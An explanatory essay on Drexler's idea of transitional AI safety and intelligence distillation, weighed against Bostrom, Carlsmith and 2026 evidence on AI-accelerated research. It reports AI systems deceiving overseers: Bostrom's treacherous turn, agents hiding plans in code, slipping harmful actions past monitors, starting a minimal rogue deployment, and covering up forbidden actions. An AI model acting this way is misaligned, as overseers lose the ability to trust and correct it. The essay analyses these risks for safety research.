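# Transitional AI safety: lowering risk before alignment is solved

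## The problem that interim safety measures were meant for

Very capable AI might arrive before anyone knows how to align it. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2015) gave the name "transitional AI safety" to measures that lower the risk for a while without solving the alignment problem, and that ideally help to solve it. He wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had published a book the year before on the dangers of machines more intelligent than humans. Bostrom suggested in the book that good solutions might be a long time coming, and Drexler took that possibility seriously.

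### Basic concepts

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. If a weak system has a badly chosen goal, its developers notice and fix it, but a system more capable than its developers may pursue the goal it actually has in ways they never thought of and cannot stop.

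Bostrom explained the standard example to the journalist Kathleen Miles in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would do better with no humans around, because humans might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. Miles asked whether a cap would help, say 100 paper clips a day for ten days. Bostrom thought it wouldn't, because the machine would then try to maximise the probability that it had hit the target exactly, and might build a more accurate counting apparatus, perhaps one the size of a planet. The goal of making humans happy also fails if the machine takes happiness to mean pleasure and puts electrodes in everyone's brain. The examples are crude, but they show that a modest-sounding goal does not by itself prevent an AI from using extreme means.

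Superintelligence is harder to define, and Drexler did not use the word quite as Bostrom did. Bostrom, in Miles's summary, defines it as any intellect that outperforms human intellect in every field. Drexler separated two things that this definition combines, the ability to learn and the competence gained by learning. Infants have almost no adult competence, yet people call them intelligent because they can learn. Drexler's later talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) added the opposite case. People call a senior expert intelligent for solving hard problems, largely regardless of the expert's capacity to learn something new. So a machine might learn far faster than any human and still know next to nothing, or it might beat every human at one task and be unable to learn a second. It is therefore clearer to speak of superintelligent-level performance, at a task or at learning, than of "a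 superintelligence", because the longer phrase does not imply that the performer has goals of its own.

Recursive improvement means using AI to make better AI, and then using the better AI in the same way. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was assuming that people could learn from the machine how to control it, and Drexler hoped for something similar fifty years later.

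In the 2018 talk, Drexler describes research and development as many fairly narrow technical tasks that developers can automate piece by piece. This is probably a more realistic picture of recursive improvement than the common one of a single machine rewriting itself. He could already point to AI systems that were beginning to design better neural networks than human experts did, and to researchers at DeepMind who had automated the choice of hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a network trains) and beaten human judgement. People feed each improvement in AI technology back into the work, so the technology improves without any system striving to become more intelligent. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent essays, lists as one of their insights that recursive improvement looks much more inevitable than "recursive self-improvement".

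The remaining distinction is between a tool that answers and an agent that acts. Drexler's favourite example of a tool is a translation program. A very good one would have to know about history, human motives and, to translate a chemistry book, chemistry. Even if it worked at a superintelligent level and had general knowledge of the world, Drexler would not call it an agent, because it only turns one string of characters into another. He used "agent", loosely, for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, and that plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, and he did not object to self-driving cars. His 2015 report is about the danger of strong agency, which means pursuing long-range goals in the wider world by making plans and carrying them out. He admitted that the boundary is not sharp, and in the talk he described a spectrum with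 cars at one end and, further up, systems that plan military strategy.

Bostrom was warier of the tool end of that spectrum. He used "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, and "genie" for one that carries out a command and then waits for another. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading guide to his book, he thought an oracle might be a mere tool or a full agent whose only permitted action is to answer. A user who sees only the answers could have trouble telling which. Bostrom therefore discussed ways to constrain an oracle, either by shaping its motives or by limiting what it can do. He also thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from those of its users, an idea close to Drexler's.

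The distinction has become more important in practice since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says the important difference between AI agents and earlier generative models is that agents can act and directly affect their surroundings. It describes the deployment of agents as a major focus of the industry over the past year.

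### Why Bostrom expected a solution to come late

Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the whole task of engineering a superintelligence that is safe and friendly to humans. In a commentary for CNN about his book, he wrote that the problem ought to be solvable in principle but that people might not solve it in time. He had several reasons, some stronger than others.

People must get alignment right on the first try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but an unfriendly superintelligence would not let anyone try again. The problem also has a non-technical part. Even if engineers could give a machine any goal, someone would still have to choose the goal, and earlier generations might have chosen one that endorsed slavery or human sacrifice. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the present generation is free of blind spots.

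A more specific worry is that safety tests can mislead. In a passage from the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which every advance makes AI safer. Smarter cars crash less, and more precise weapons kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in an isolated environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. They release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The AI may have behaved well only until it was strong enough to strike, but the turn can also happen without a long-laid plan. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might at first have no better method than giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it becomes capable enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. In both cases,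 good results in early tests are poor evidence about the later system. This is a problem for Drexler as well as for ordinary developers, since he too hoped to learn from experiments before the full solution was ready.

Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after, and past some point humans would no longer be the ones improving the machines. That would leave little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

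Bostrom told Miles that maybe six people were working on the problem full time, while there were enormous commercial incentives to make progress in software and hardware. He said the sensible course would be to postpone superintelligence until people had figured out how to build it safely, and then perhaps to wait another generation or two in case they had overlooked something. But he did not believe humanity could pause, and he thought attempts to slow computer science or chip manufacturing as a whole would probably fail.

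These arguments concerned systems that nobody had built, and Bostrom held them less firmly than his reputation might suggest. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) wrote that recent work had made the problem look harder than one might have supposed, but that it was early days, an easy solution might turn up, and things might even work out without any special effort. He recommended a broad probability distribution over dates because there was so little evidence. His head count of six is now the most outdated of his points. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and though by no means all of them work on control full time, the field clearly has more than six people.

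The mismatch in timing has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems become more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report's subject is broader than Bostrom's and includes harms that are already happening, but the difficulty is similar because AI capabilities still arrive before people understand them.

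### From a conversation with Minsky to the 2015 report

Drexler's ideas are much older than Bostrom's book. He says he began to worry about AI around 1977, when he started studying advanced molecular technologies, the work that later made him well known. Around 1990 he discussed the subject with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who was then chairing his doctoral committee at MIT.

He remembered Minsky's remark that learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water for an infant, and that converting the resources of the universe into computers could likewise be a subgoal for a machine trying to play perfect chess. As in the paper-clip problem, a small goal may call for a very large capability. The danger depends on which subgoals a system is able to pursue, which is why the infant is harmless and the chess machine is not. This is a natural starting point for his later proposal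 to limit what AI systems know and can do, and to postpone the question of their ultimate goals.

Around the same time, Drexler outlined to Minsky some strategies for managing AI systems that nobody could trust, and Minsky suggested that he write them up. Drexler reported in 2015 that "procrastination ensued", and in the 2018 talk he apologised for decades of procrastination on something important.

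Drexler finally wrote up his ideas after a talk he gave at the Future of Humanity Institute on 4 December 2014, five months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, suggested a brief summary, which appeared in April 2015 as a 17-page technical report. Drexler assumed that his readers already knew the problems in Bostrom's book, and he deliberately chose a hard version of them, in which the systems are opaque, there is strong pressure to use them and no adequate solution is ready. His central technique is intelligence distillation, which uses AI to produce the most compact system that can still learn generally. He also described other ways of controlling what a system knows and, in an appendix, how specialised systems might together do engineering design. Drexler (2019) developed the ideas about specialised systems much further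 in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report with the same title as his talk.

The 2015 report is a sketch. Drexler noted in a disclaimer that it follows the content of the talk and does without "the apparatus of scholarly citation". It also contains no experiments. Drexler supported his claims with analogies (to infants, to engineering teams, to the machine learning of the day) and with general reasoning about information. He could hardly have done otherwise in 2015, because the systems he was writing about did not exist. The report is useful for the options it describes, but it provides very little evidence that they work.

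Drexler left open what marks the boundary between a low-risk tool and a high-risk agent, which of his safeguards would fail together, and whether superintelligent assistance could help people solve the problem of AI values. The Future of Humanity Institute also called the range of safe applications an open question when it announced the report.

### Three expected benefits

Drexler expected transitional measures to help in three ways. They can give researchers more time to study the fundamental problems of long-term AI control. They can let people experiment with working AI technologies, including ones that behave in surprising ways. They may also let people apply superintelligent-level problem-solving to managing superintelligence.

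Drexler wrote that the measures "can" bring the first two benefits but "may" bring the third. He was therefore least sure of the third, yet he introduced it with the words "perhaps crucially" and, at the end of the report, called it perhaps the most important motivation for the whole line of research. The third benefit is also the closest to Good's proviso, but Drexler did not want to rely on the machine being docile. He wanted to arrange things so that people could use its answers even if it was not docile.

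Readers can judge the three benefits separately from the report's techniques, because there are other ways to pursue each one. Developers can gain time by slowing down. Researchers can learn from experiments on existing AI systems, and can use ordinary language models for alignment work without distilling anything. All three benefits would therefore be worth pursuing even if intelligence distillation proved impossible. Distillation might also work exactly as Drexler described and still not gain any time, for instance because a competitor did not use it.

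## What makes a safety measure transitional

Drexler worked out his measures for one particular predicament, which he called the reference problem situation. It has four conditions:

1. AI technology has come to the point where recursive improvement is rapid and has no evident limit.
2. The emerging superintelligent-level systems are opaque, so people cannot really tell what the systems know or how they work.
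3. The pressure to apply AI is so strong that people will use these systems widely.
4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the dangers of superintelligent agents that is ready to implement.

Drexler thought it unwise to count on escaping the pressure by not using the systems, because competition drives research forward and the profits could be extraordinary. There are also better reasons to use them, since they might add greatly to scientific knowledge, wealth, health and perhaps security. So he looked for low-risk ways of using them. He was deliberately pessimistic about opacity, because a measure that works on a system nobody can see into should also work on a more transparent one.

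### Two paths from one threshold

Drexler compared two ways in which things could go from there, one ending in unsafe agents and the other in low-risk tools.

| Path to unsafe agents | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| Recursive improvement runs on without guidance | Developers measure recursive improvement and can repeat it |
| A superintelligent system emerges | The product is a superintelligent-level learner with as little content as possible |
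| It gains broad knowledge of the world | Developers tutor systems based on it in special subjects |
| It forms explicit long-range goals | These systems look for solutions to problems that people give them |
| It makes plans for action on a global scale | They compute with the resources assigned to them |
| It finds effective means to carry out its plans | They finish a task by delivering an answer |

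Both paths include recursive improvement and lead to superintelligent-level performance. On the left path, each later step adds another ingredient of strong agency. On the right path, people supply the knowledge, the problem and the computing resources, and the system's role ends when it gives the answer.

The top line of the tool path builds on existing practice. Developers already save copies of a system's state as they go (checkpoints) and record the steps that led to the next interesting result, so when something worrying appears, they can return to an earlier state and proceed differently.

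The tool path also depends on Drexler's assumption that AI systems become capable of recursive improvement before they become dangerous as agents. If they did not, he supposed that developers could restore that order by returning to an early checkpoint that gave no cause for concern and developing recursive improvement again, under control, by another route.

The order matters because an AI does much of the work in Drexler's scheme. An existing system, which nobody understands, has to rewrite an AI system into a smaller and emptier one. If the existing system has no long-range goals, this is a technical job that it may do well or badly. If it has such goals and understands what is going on, it might hide its plans inside structures that the task needs. Drexler raised this possibility, but he called the adversarial situation avoidable and relied on applying his controls in a "non-adversarial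 context". Similarly, fairly simple checks will find the mistakes in the books of a muddled but honest company, but they may find nothing if the company writes its books to deceive auditors.

Developers who cannot see inside their systems cannot easily tell which earlier checkpoint is harmless to go back to. They could choose by capability instead, picking a checkpoint so early that the system was too weak to do damage whatever its goals were. That seems workable, but the earlier the checkpoint, the more development they have to repeat, and the pressure to use AI continues in the meantime.

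### The definition and its neighbours

A transitional measure must lower the risk from AI now. It does not have to solve alignment, but ideally it should help people towards a solution. Drexler considered it "so much the better" if a method of reducing risk also contributes to the comprehensive solution.

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes each developer's capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, from its safety range, the most powerful systems it can build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. A full solution would extend the range to superintelligence. A transitional measure widens the range somewhat or holds the frontier back for a while.

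A permanent ban on superintelligent agents is not transitional either, because it is not a step toward a later stage. People would avoid the alignment problem by never building such agents. Carlsmith would accept this outcome if necessary, but he classes it as a way to avoid failure that sacrifices a lot.

Carlsmith's nearest concept is the "waystation", an intermediate milestone that people can plan around, such as a global pause or safe access to AI labour short of superintelligence. Because a transitional measure is something people do rather than a milestone they reach, the two often go together. Carlsmith also expects a good waystation to make it clear why the rest of the way is much easier from there, which Drexler's definition does not require.

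Pivotal acts differ more from transitional measures. A pivotal act is a single action, performed with the help of AI, that drastically improves the world's position on AI safety. Supporters may accept a great deal of danger to get one. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of alignment research, as willing to accept a powerful AI that performs such a task if the chance of it killing over a billion people is less than even. A transitional measure could never carry that much danger, because it has to lower the risk now. Carlsmith objects to the concept of a pivotal act because improvement may come from a very large number of actions by many people and systems, none of them decisive. Most transitional measures would be actions of that kind.

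Differential technological development means speeding up beneficial technologies relative to harmful ones. Vitalik Buterin's version, "d/acc", favours defensive technologies and, as Carlsmith points out, covers problems as different as Covid and authoritarianism. Differential technological development concerns which technologies arrive first, whereas a transitional measure may only change how people use an AI system they already have. The categories overlap, since promoting Drexler's tools ahead of general agents would be both.

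### Four test cases

A narrow tool that designs aircraft parts at a superintelligent level and does nothing else may be perfectly safe, but that does not lower the risk from other products. The tool becomes a transitional measure only if people use it in place of something more dangerous. A company that buys it and also lets a general agent run its factories has not reduced its risk. The reduction in risk depends on what users would otherwise have done, so it can't be judged from the tool's safety alone.

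A filter on outputs qualifies more easily as a transitional measure, if it stops things that matter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses something similar on its own AI agents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that a monitor checks the agents' actions before they carry them out, and blocks or adjusts the dangerous ones. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. These blocked actions, over 20,000 in a month, might have done some harm, and a record of them could be useful to alignment researchers. But the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. A filter is transitional because more capable agents may be better at getting harmful actions past it.

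A one-year halt is harder to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment researchers need two more years and that the chance of catastrophe is 2% in the first year, 10% in the second, and zero after that. The chance over both years is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. If a halt comes first, nothing dangerous happens for a year. If alignment research continues as usual during the halt, it finishes before the 10% year begins, and the total risk falls to 2%. But if the researchers can't make progress without access to more capable systems, both dangerous years still lie ahead and the total remains 11.8%. The halt lowers the risk during its own year in both cases, but its lasting value depends on what people can do in that time.

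Some measures lower the risk this year but raise it later. For example, a company might put an AI system in charge of its computer security. Break-ins would become rarer at once, but two years later a much more capable successor would have inherited access to everything the company owns. Such a measure might cut the first year's risk from 2% to 1% and increase the second year's from 10% to 12%. The total risk would then be 1 − 0.99 × 0.88, or 12.9%, compared with 11.8% without the measure.

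Taken literally, the definition includes this last measure, since it does lower the risk for a time. Drexler can't have wanted that, because he hoped to get people safely to a solution. The definition should also require that a transitional measure lower the risk now without raising the total risk over the period until a solution is ready. Nobody can calculate that total in practice, but considering it changes which measures look attractive. In particular, it weakens the case for any measure that works by giving AI systems more access or authority.

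### The argument for interim measures

Drexler never set out his case in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI may reach rapid recursive improvement before anyone has an adequate solution to alignment.
2. If it does, people will use the resulting systems anyway.
3. Using them without special precautions carries a serious risk of disaster.
4. Some precautions would lower that risk without a full solution, at a price that developers will pay.
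5. These precautions would not add more risk later than they remove at first.

If all five premises are true, people should start preparing such precautions now, alongside the search for a solution. The first premise only needs to be about what may happen, since people prepare for many things they do not expect. Advocates of a lasting ban have to deny the second premise, or at least think that politics can make it false.

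The fourth premise has the least support. Drexler argued that his methods were close to existing practice. Machine-learning researchers already kept a learning system separate from its training data because this made results easier to reproduce and compare, so developers would mostly be continuing a practice they liked. He also listed the costs and delays of safeguards as research questions, which suggests he knew that a safe method is no use if nobody adopts it. Some people doubt the premise for a more fundamental reason. Carlsmith describes the view that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. That would rule out the most ambitious transitional measures, though not a halt.

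An obvious objection to the fifth premise is that interim measures make people feel safer than they are. A company with a monitor and a filter may release a system it would otherwise have held back. A stopgap that works fairly well also reduces the pressure to find something better, and may become permanent. Carlsmith has a related worry about plans to race to the brink and brake at the last second. He thinks people are right to doubt whether anyone will brake in time, and racing builds its own momentum.

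The strength of the objection depends on what developers would do without the measure. A mediocre safeguard does harm if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back, but it helps if the company would have released the system anyway. The objection is therefore weakest in the reference problem situation, where the pressure to use AI is so overwhelming that developers would go ahead without the safeguard, and it gets stronger the more willing developers are to stop.

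The remaining worry is that a transitional measure will become permanent. The best response is to set an expiry condition for each measure in advance, such as a level of capability beyond which nobody should rely on it. Drexler did not do this, but he acknowledged that his techniques cannot ensure safety in themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system whose capabilities are effectively unconstrained. An expiry condition only helps if something happens when it is met. Anthropic provided an early test of this in November 2026.

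### The four conditions in late 2026

The best public evidence on recursive improvement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data about Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On a composite of benchmarks, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

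The estimate is not very firm. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes 80% of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of this on trust.

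A doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra growth, so they have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. The model is crude and Cotra calls the result very uncertain,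 but a factor of two for the whole company is clearly compatible with enormous changes in how its researchers work.

Anthropic has tried to measure those changes directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its method, and IT之家 reported the details. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while humans supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. A Claude model may be biased when grading Claude's work, but a modest bias would hardly account for a rise this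 large in six months.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market flotation filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with automation plausibly causing a substantial part of it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic may count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, and it based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Counting expected doublings makes sense because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But the public cannot check the forecasts. Anthropic showed METR some forecasts for a future model, but its redactions kept METR from passing them on. METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*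 (2026), which covered models of 15 July, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

When Anthropic met the threshold, very little happened immediately. The company said it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, and publishing risk reports for outside review. These measures are sensible, but none of them stops development. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the industry as a whole, but Zinner quotes its statement that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". People who worry that interim measures become permanent can fairly cite this as a case where meeting a threshold mostly leads to more monitoring.

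On balance, AI now looks close to the threshold that Drexler described, which it certainly was not in 2015. At one leading company, improvement is rapid and AI is probably the main cause. It is less clear whether the improvement is open-ended. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows at what point friction will slow it. Growth that feeds on itself usually flattens out eventually.

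The condition of opacity still mostly holds. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, had long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully, but Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year they have moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers can often learn what a model is doing more easily by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. Researchers can now monitor some internal activity directly, but leading models are still opaque in Drexler's sense, because nobody can list what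 they have learned.

Anthropic's S-1 filing provides some evidence of commercial pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as presenting recursive improvement as the core of the business plan and saying the company would lose to its rivals without it. He also reads it as ruling out slowing down alone, even though Anthropic's chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown. No one has an adequate solution to alignment, either. Lindsey mentions models that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

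### Whether recursive improvement still comes before agency

Drexler expected AI that can improve AI to arrive before AI that is dangerous as an agent, but developers have built the two together. The systems that lead a quarter of Anthropic's research are agents. They take actions on the company's computers, which is part of what makes them useful for research.

Current AI systems may not have strong agency yet. In 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report March – June 2026*). That is far short of carrying out plans on a global scale, but the non-adversarial context can disappear well before strong agency arrives. Hiding something in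 a piece of code takes much less ability than taking over the world, and a careful developer will check for it if a model plausibly has a motive to do it.

Drexler's fallback was to return to an early checkpoint and try again. Developers have older, weaker models to return to, but it is hard to decide who should redevelop the technology. If today's agents do it, the developer is letting systems it has doubts about shape their own replacements. If humans do it with only the older models to help them, they lose most of the recent acceleration. By METR's estimate, they would return to near the pace of 2024 and 2025 while their competitors continued at twice that pace. One company is unlikely to choose this alone, though several might agree to it.

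Losing the assumption affects some of Drexler's techniques more than others. Controlling what information reaches a system, or starting every task from the same saved state, can work whether or not the system cooperates, but asking an opaque system to write a smaller and cleaner one depends much more on its cooperation.

Carlsmith offers a weaker assumption that might be enough. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but are unable to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The systems may have bad motives, as long as they have no way to succeed. This is a more realistic hope in late 2026 than a non-adversarial context, but people would have to treat the AI's work as possibly hostile and check it accordingly. Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot will exist or last long, and it will end sooner if capabilities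 are now growing at twice the old rate.

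## Distilling a learner and limiting what it knows

Intelligence distillation applies Drexler's distinction between learning and competence. If developers could build a system that learns very well but knows almost nothing, they could decide what to teach it. Drexler's other techniques keep the system from learning things it does not need for its work.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) of a thing is the length of the shortest description that is enough to rebuild it. A file of a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

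Statisticians use the idea to choose between theories. The best theory is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the theory and then the data given the theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. A theory that lists every toss fits the data perfectly but takes 1,000 bits. Stating that the coin lands heads 90% of the time takes perhaps 10 bits, and a code that uses this bias can record the tosses in about 469 more, for a total of about 479. Minimising the total favours finding a pattern over memorising, which is why minimum description length (MDL) methods often help a learning system generalise to new cases.

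Drexler applied the measure to the AI system itself. A system's description includes its program and everything it has stored. Storing many facts makes the description long, but a system that can learn the same facts when someone teaches them may have a short one.

### From smarter to smallest

In the reference problem situation, AI systems can already write better AI systems. Drexler treats this as an operation, "Improve", with three inputs: a base AI, the object AI it rewrites, and the metric that defines success, which he then changes.

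1. Improve(base AI, object AI, smarter). The base AI rewrites the object AI so that it scores higher on a broad set of tasks. Repeating this gives ordinary recursive improvement.
2. Improve(base AI, object AI, smaller). The new system must still do the tasks adequately, but the base AI now tries to reduce its size.
3. Improve(initial AI, initial AI, minimum description length). The same AI is both the worker and the thing to rewrite. It looks for the most compact system that can still learn generally and carry out recursive improvement.

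Drexler saw the last operation as the same kind of task as writing a compact program that can learn chess. He thought it didn't raise the special worries people have about self-modifying machines.

The choice of tests matters most. In the last operation, candidates study a suitable curriculum before taking their tests. Storing what the curriculum will teach makes a candidate longer without raising its score.

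Vocabulary is a good example. A word of six or seven letters takes about 30 bits to spell out, so a list of 50,000 words takes 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. That is a lot for a program in which every byte counts, so a good distillation drops the whole list if the curriculum covers the language. The learner cannot recover the list by reasoning alone, because reasoning would not tell it which language's words to produce. Drexler's examples are Chinese, English, Klingon and Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language.

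Much other knowledge is contingent in the same way. Nobody can deduce history or most of biology, and even chemistry depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. Drexler presumed that a distilled learner has to keep only knowledge from mathematics, logic, statistics and similar subjects. He cited the human infant as a precedent. Infants have strong expectations about the abstract structure of language but hardly any about particular words, and they can still grow up to be professors.

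AI developers now use "distillation" to mean training a small model to imitate a large one, which passes on as much of the large model's knowledge as will fit. Drexler wanted nearly the opposite, to pass on the ability to learn without the knowledge. His scheme then expands the compact learner before anyone teaches it, presumably because the shortest version of a program is often slow.

### Controlling what the learner picks up later

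Knowledge metering means controlling and recording what information reaches the learner. Each copy gets generic lessons in how to learn, then audited lessons in one speciality, such as the combined structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft. Metering is useful because it works even when developers can't read a system's internal numbers. If the distilled learner was too small to hold a street plan of Paris and no lesson touched on the subject, developers can be confident that the system does not know the streets of Paris.

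Checkpoint/restart starts every task from the same saved state, so the system can't combine information from different tasks. A request to design a bridge reveals something about the river, the client and the state of local engineering, and a thousand requests together reveal much more. Drexler also allowed a more relaxed policy, in which developers keep the finished theorems, circuits or mechanical designs in a compact standard form, so that technical learning accumulates without the incidental information. Restarts also help with ordinary engineering, because a system that stays the same from task to task behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

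Chatbots come close to this by default, because their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed between conversations. But many products now let a model keep notes on its users and past work, which makes it more useful. An agent that works for days on one task also gathers plenty of information without being restarted.

After teaching the learner, developers can distil it a second time, now seeking the smallest system that still does one specialised job. This also removes the ability to learn more, which the job no longer requires, and leaves a specialist with fixed knowledge. Drexler made this step optional. It would suit a circuit designer better than a research assistant, whose job is largely learning.

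### Whether distillation removes plans

Drexler expected distillation to remove plans along with facts. Representing a plan takes information, and a specific plan for acting in the outside world needs a lot of contingent detail that is useless for learning in general. This seems right for detailed plans. A 10,000-word plan for breaking into a particular company's computers would take about 300,000 bits at the rate used above, and it would refer to machines and people that the learner otherwise has no record of.

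A 20-word goal takes only about 600 bits, or 1/2,500 of the vocabulary list. Compression therefore creates strong pressure to remove vocabulary but almost none to remove a short goal, which could easily survive if the search for the most compact system is even slightly imperfect. A capable system that kept its goal but lost all its plans could make new plans once it had learned enough about the world.

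A partial answer is that many goals take more information to specify than they seem to. A goal about paper clips needs some specification of a paper clip, and an empty learner has none. But goals like acquiring resources or staying switched on need very little knowledge of the particular world, and those are the goals that make people worry about strong agency. A drive to gather information might even help a system pass tests of learning, in which case distillation would preserve it by design.

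### Objections to distillation and metering

A sufficiently capable system may infer a lot from very little. Drexler admitted in 2015 that the extent of such inference may be extraordinarily hard to judge when the input includes samples of informal knowledge about the world. He replied that nobody can guess a vocabulary, but that only covers facts unrelated to the input. For example, no system, however intelligent, could derive the English word for "river" from number theory. But an aircraft design problem includes the density of the air, the strength of gravity and the size of a seat, and a clever system might use these to learn a fair amount about the planet and its inhabitants.

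Withheld knowledge leaking into the training data is a more common danger than the model inferring it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its developers had trained it on English documents. The documents contained occasional scraps of French, but an auditor checking them one at a time would have classed them as English.

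Drexler answered the worry about plans hidden inside useful structures by arguing that a distillation process at a superintelligent level could replace those structures with new, compact ones: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Replacing the structures would remove any hidden plans without anyone having to find them. This is a good reply unless the system doing the replacing is the one that hid the plans. In Drexler's scheme the initial AI does the replacing, so the reply depends on the non-adversarial context he assumed.

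The word "minimum" is also too strong, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string that needs at least a million bits to describe, and print that string. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Drexler needed only the most compact system that the initial AI could construct with the resources available. This is nearly enough for a safety argument, because a working learner whose complete description fits in one megabyte contains at most one megabyte of information, whether or not a shorter version exists. But developers cannot tell whether the last few hundred bytes are necessary, and a short goal would fit in them.

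A description's length also depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with an interpreter, so lengths in two languages differ by at most the size of the interpreter, but that may still be thousands of times the size of a short goal. Drexler left the choice of language open. He thought Turing machines, the bare-bones computers of mathematical theory, were impractical, and suggested a high-level language with a library of ready-made algorithms that a description could call up by number. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The library's contents then matter a great deal for safety, because if it included an English dictionary, the learner could call up the whole vocabulary with 10 bits, and distillation would no longer remove it.

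Another objection, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, concerns an idealised predictor that runs every program consistent with the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate an entire universe, which can become very complicated even though its laws are simple. If intelligent life evolves there, its members might work out that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could then make the predictions accurate until a false one served their purposes.

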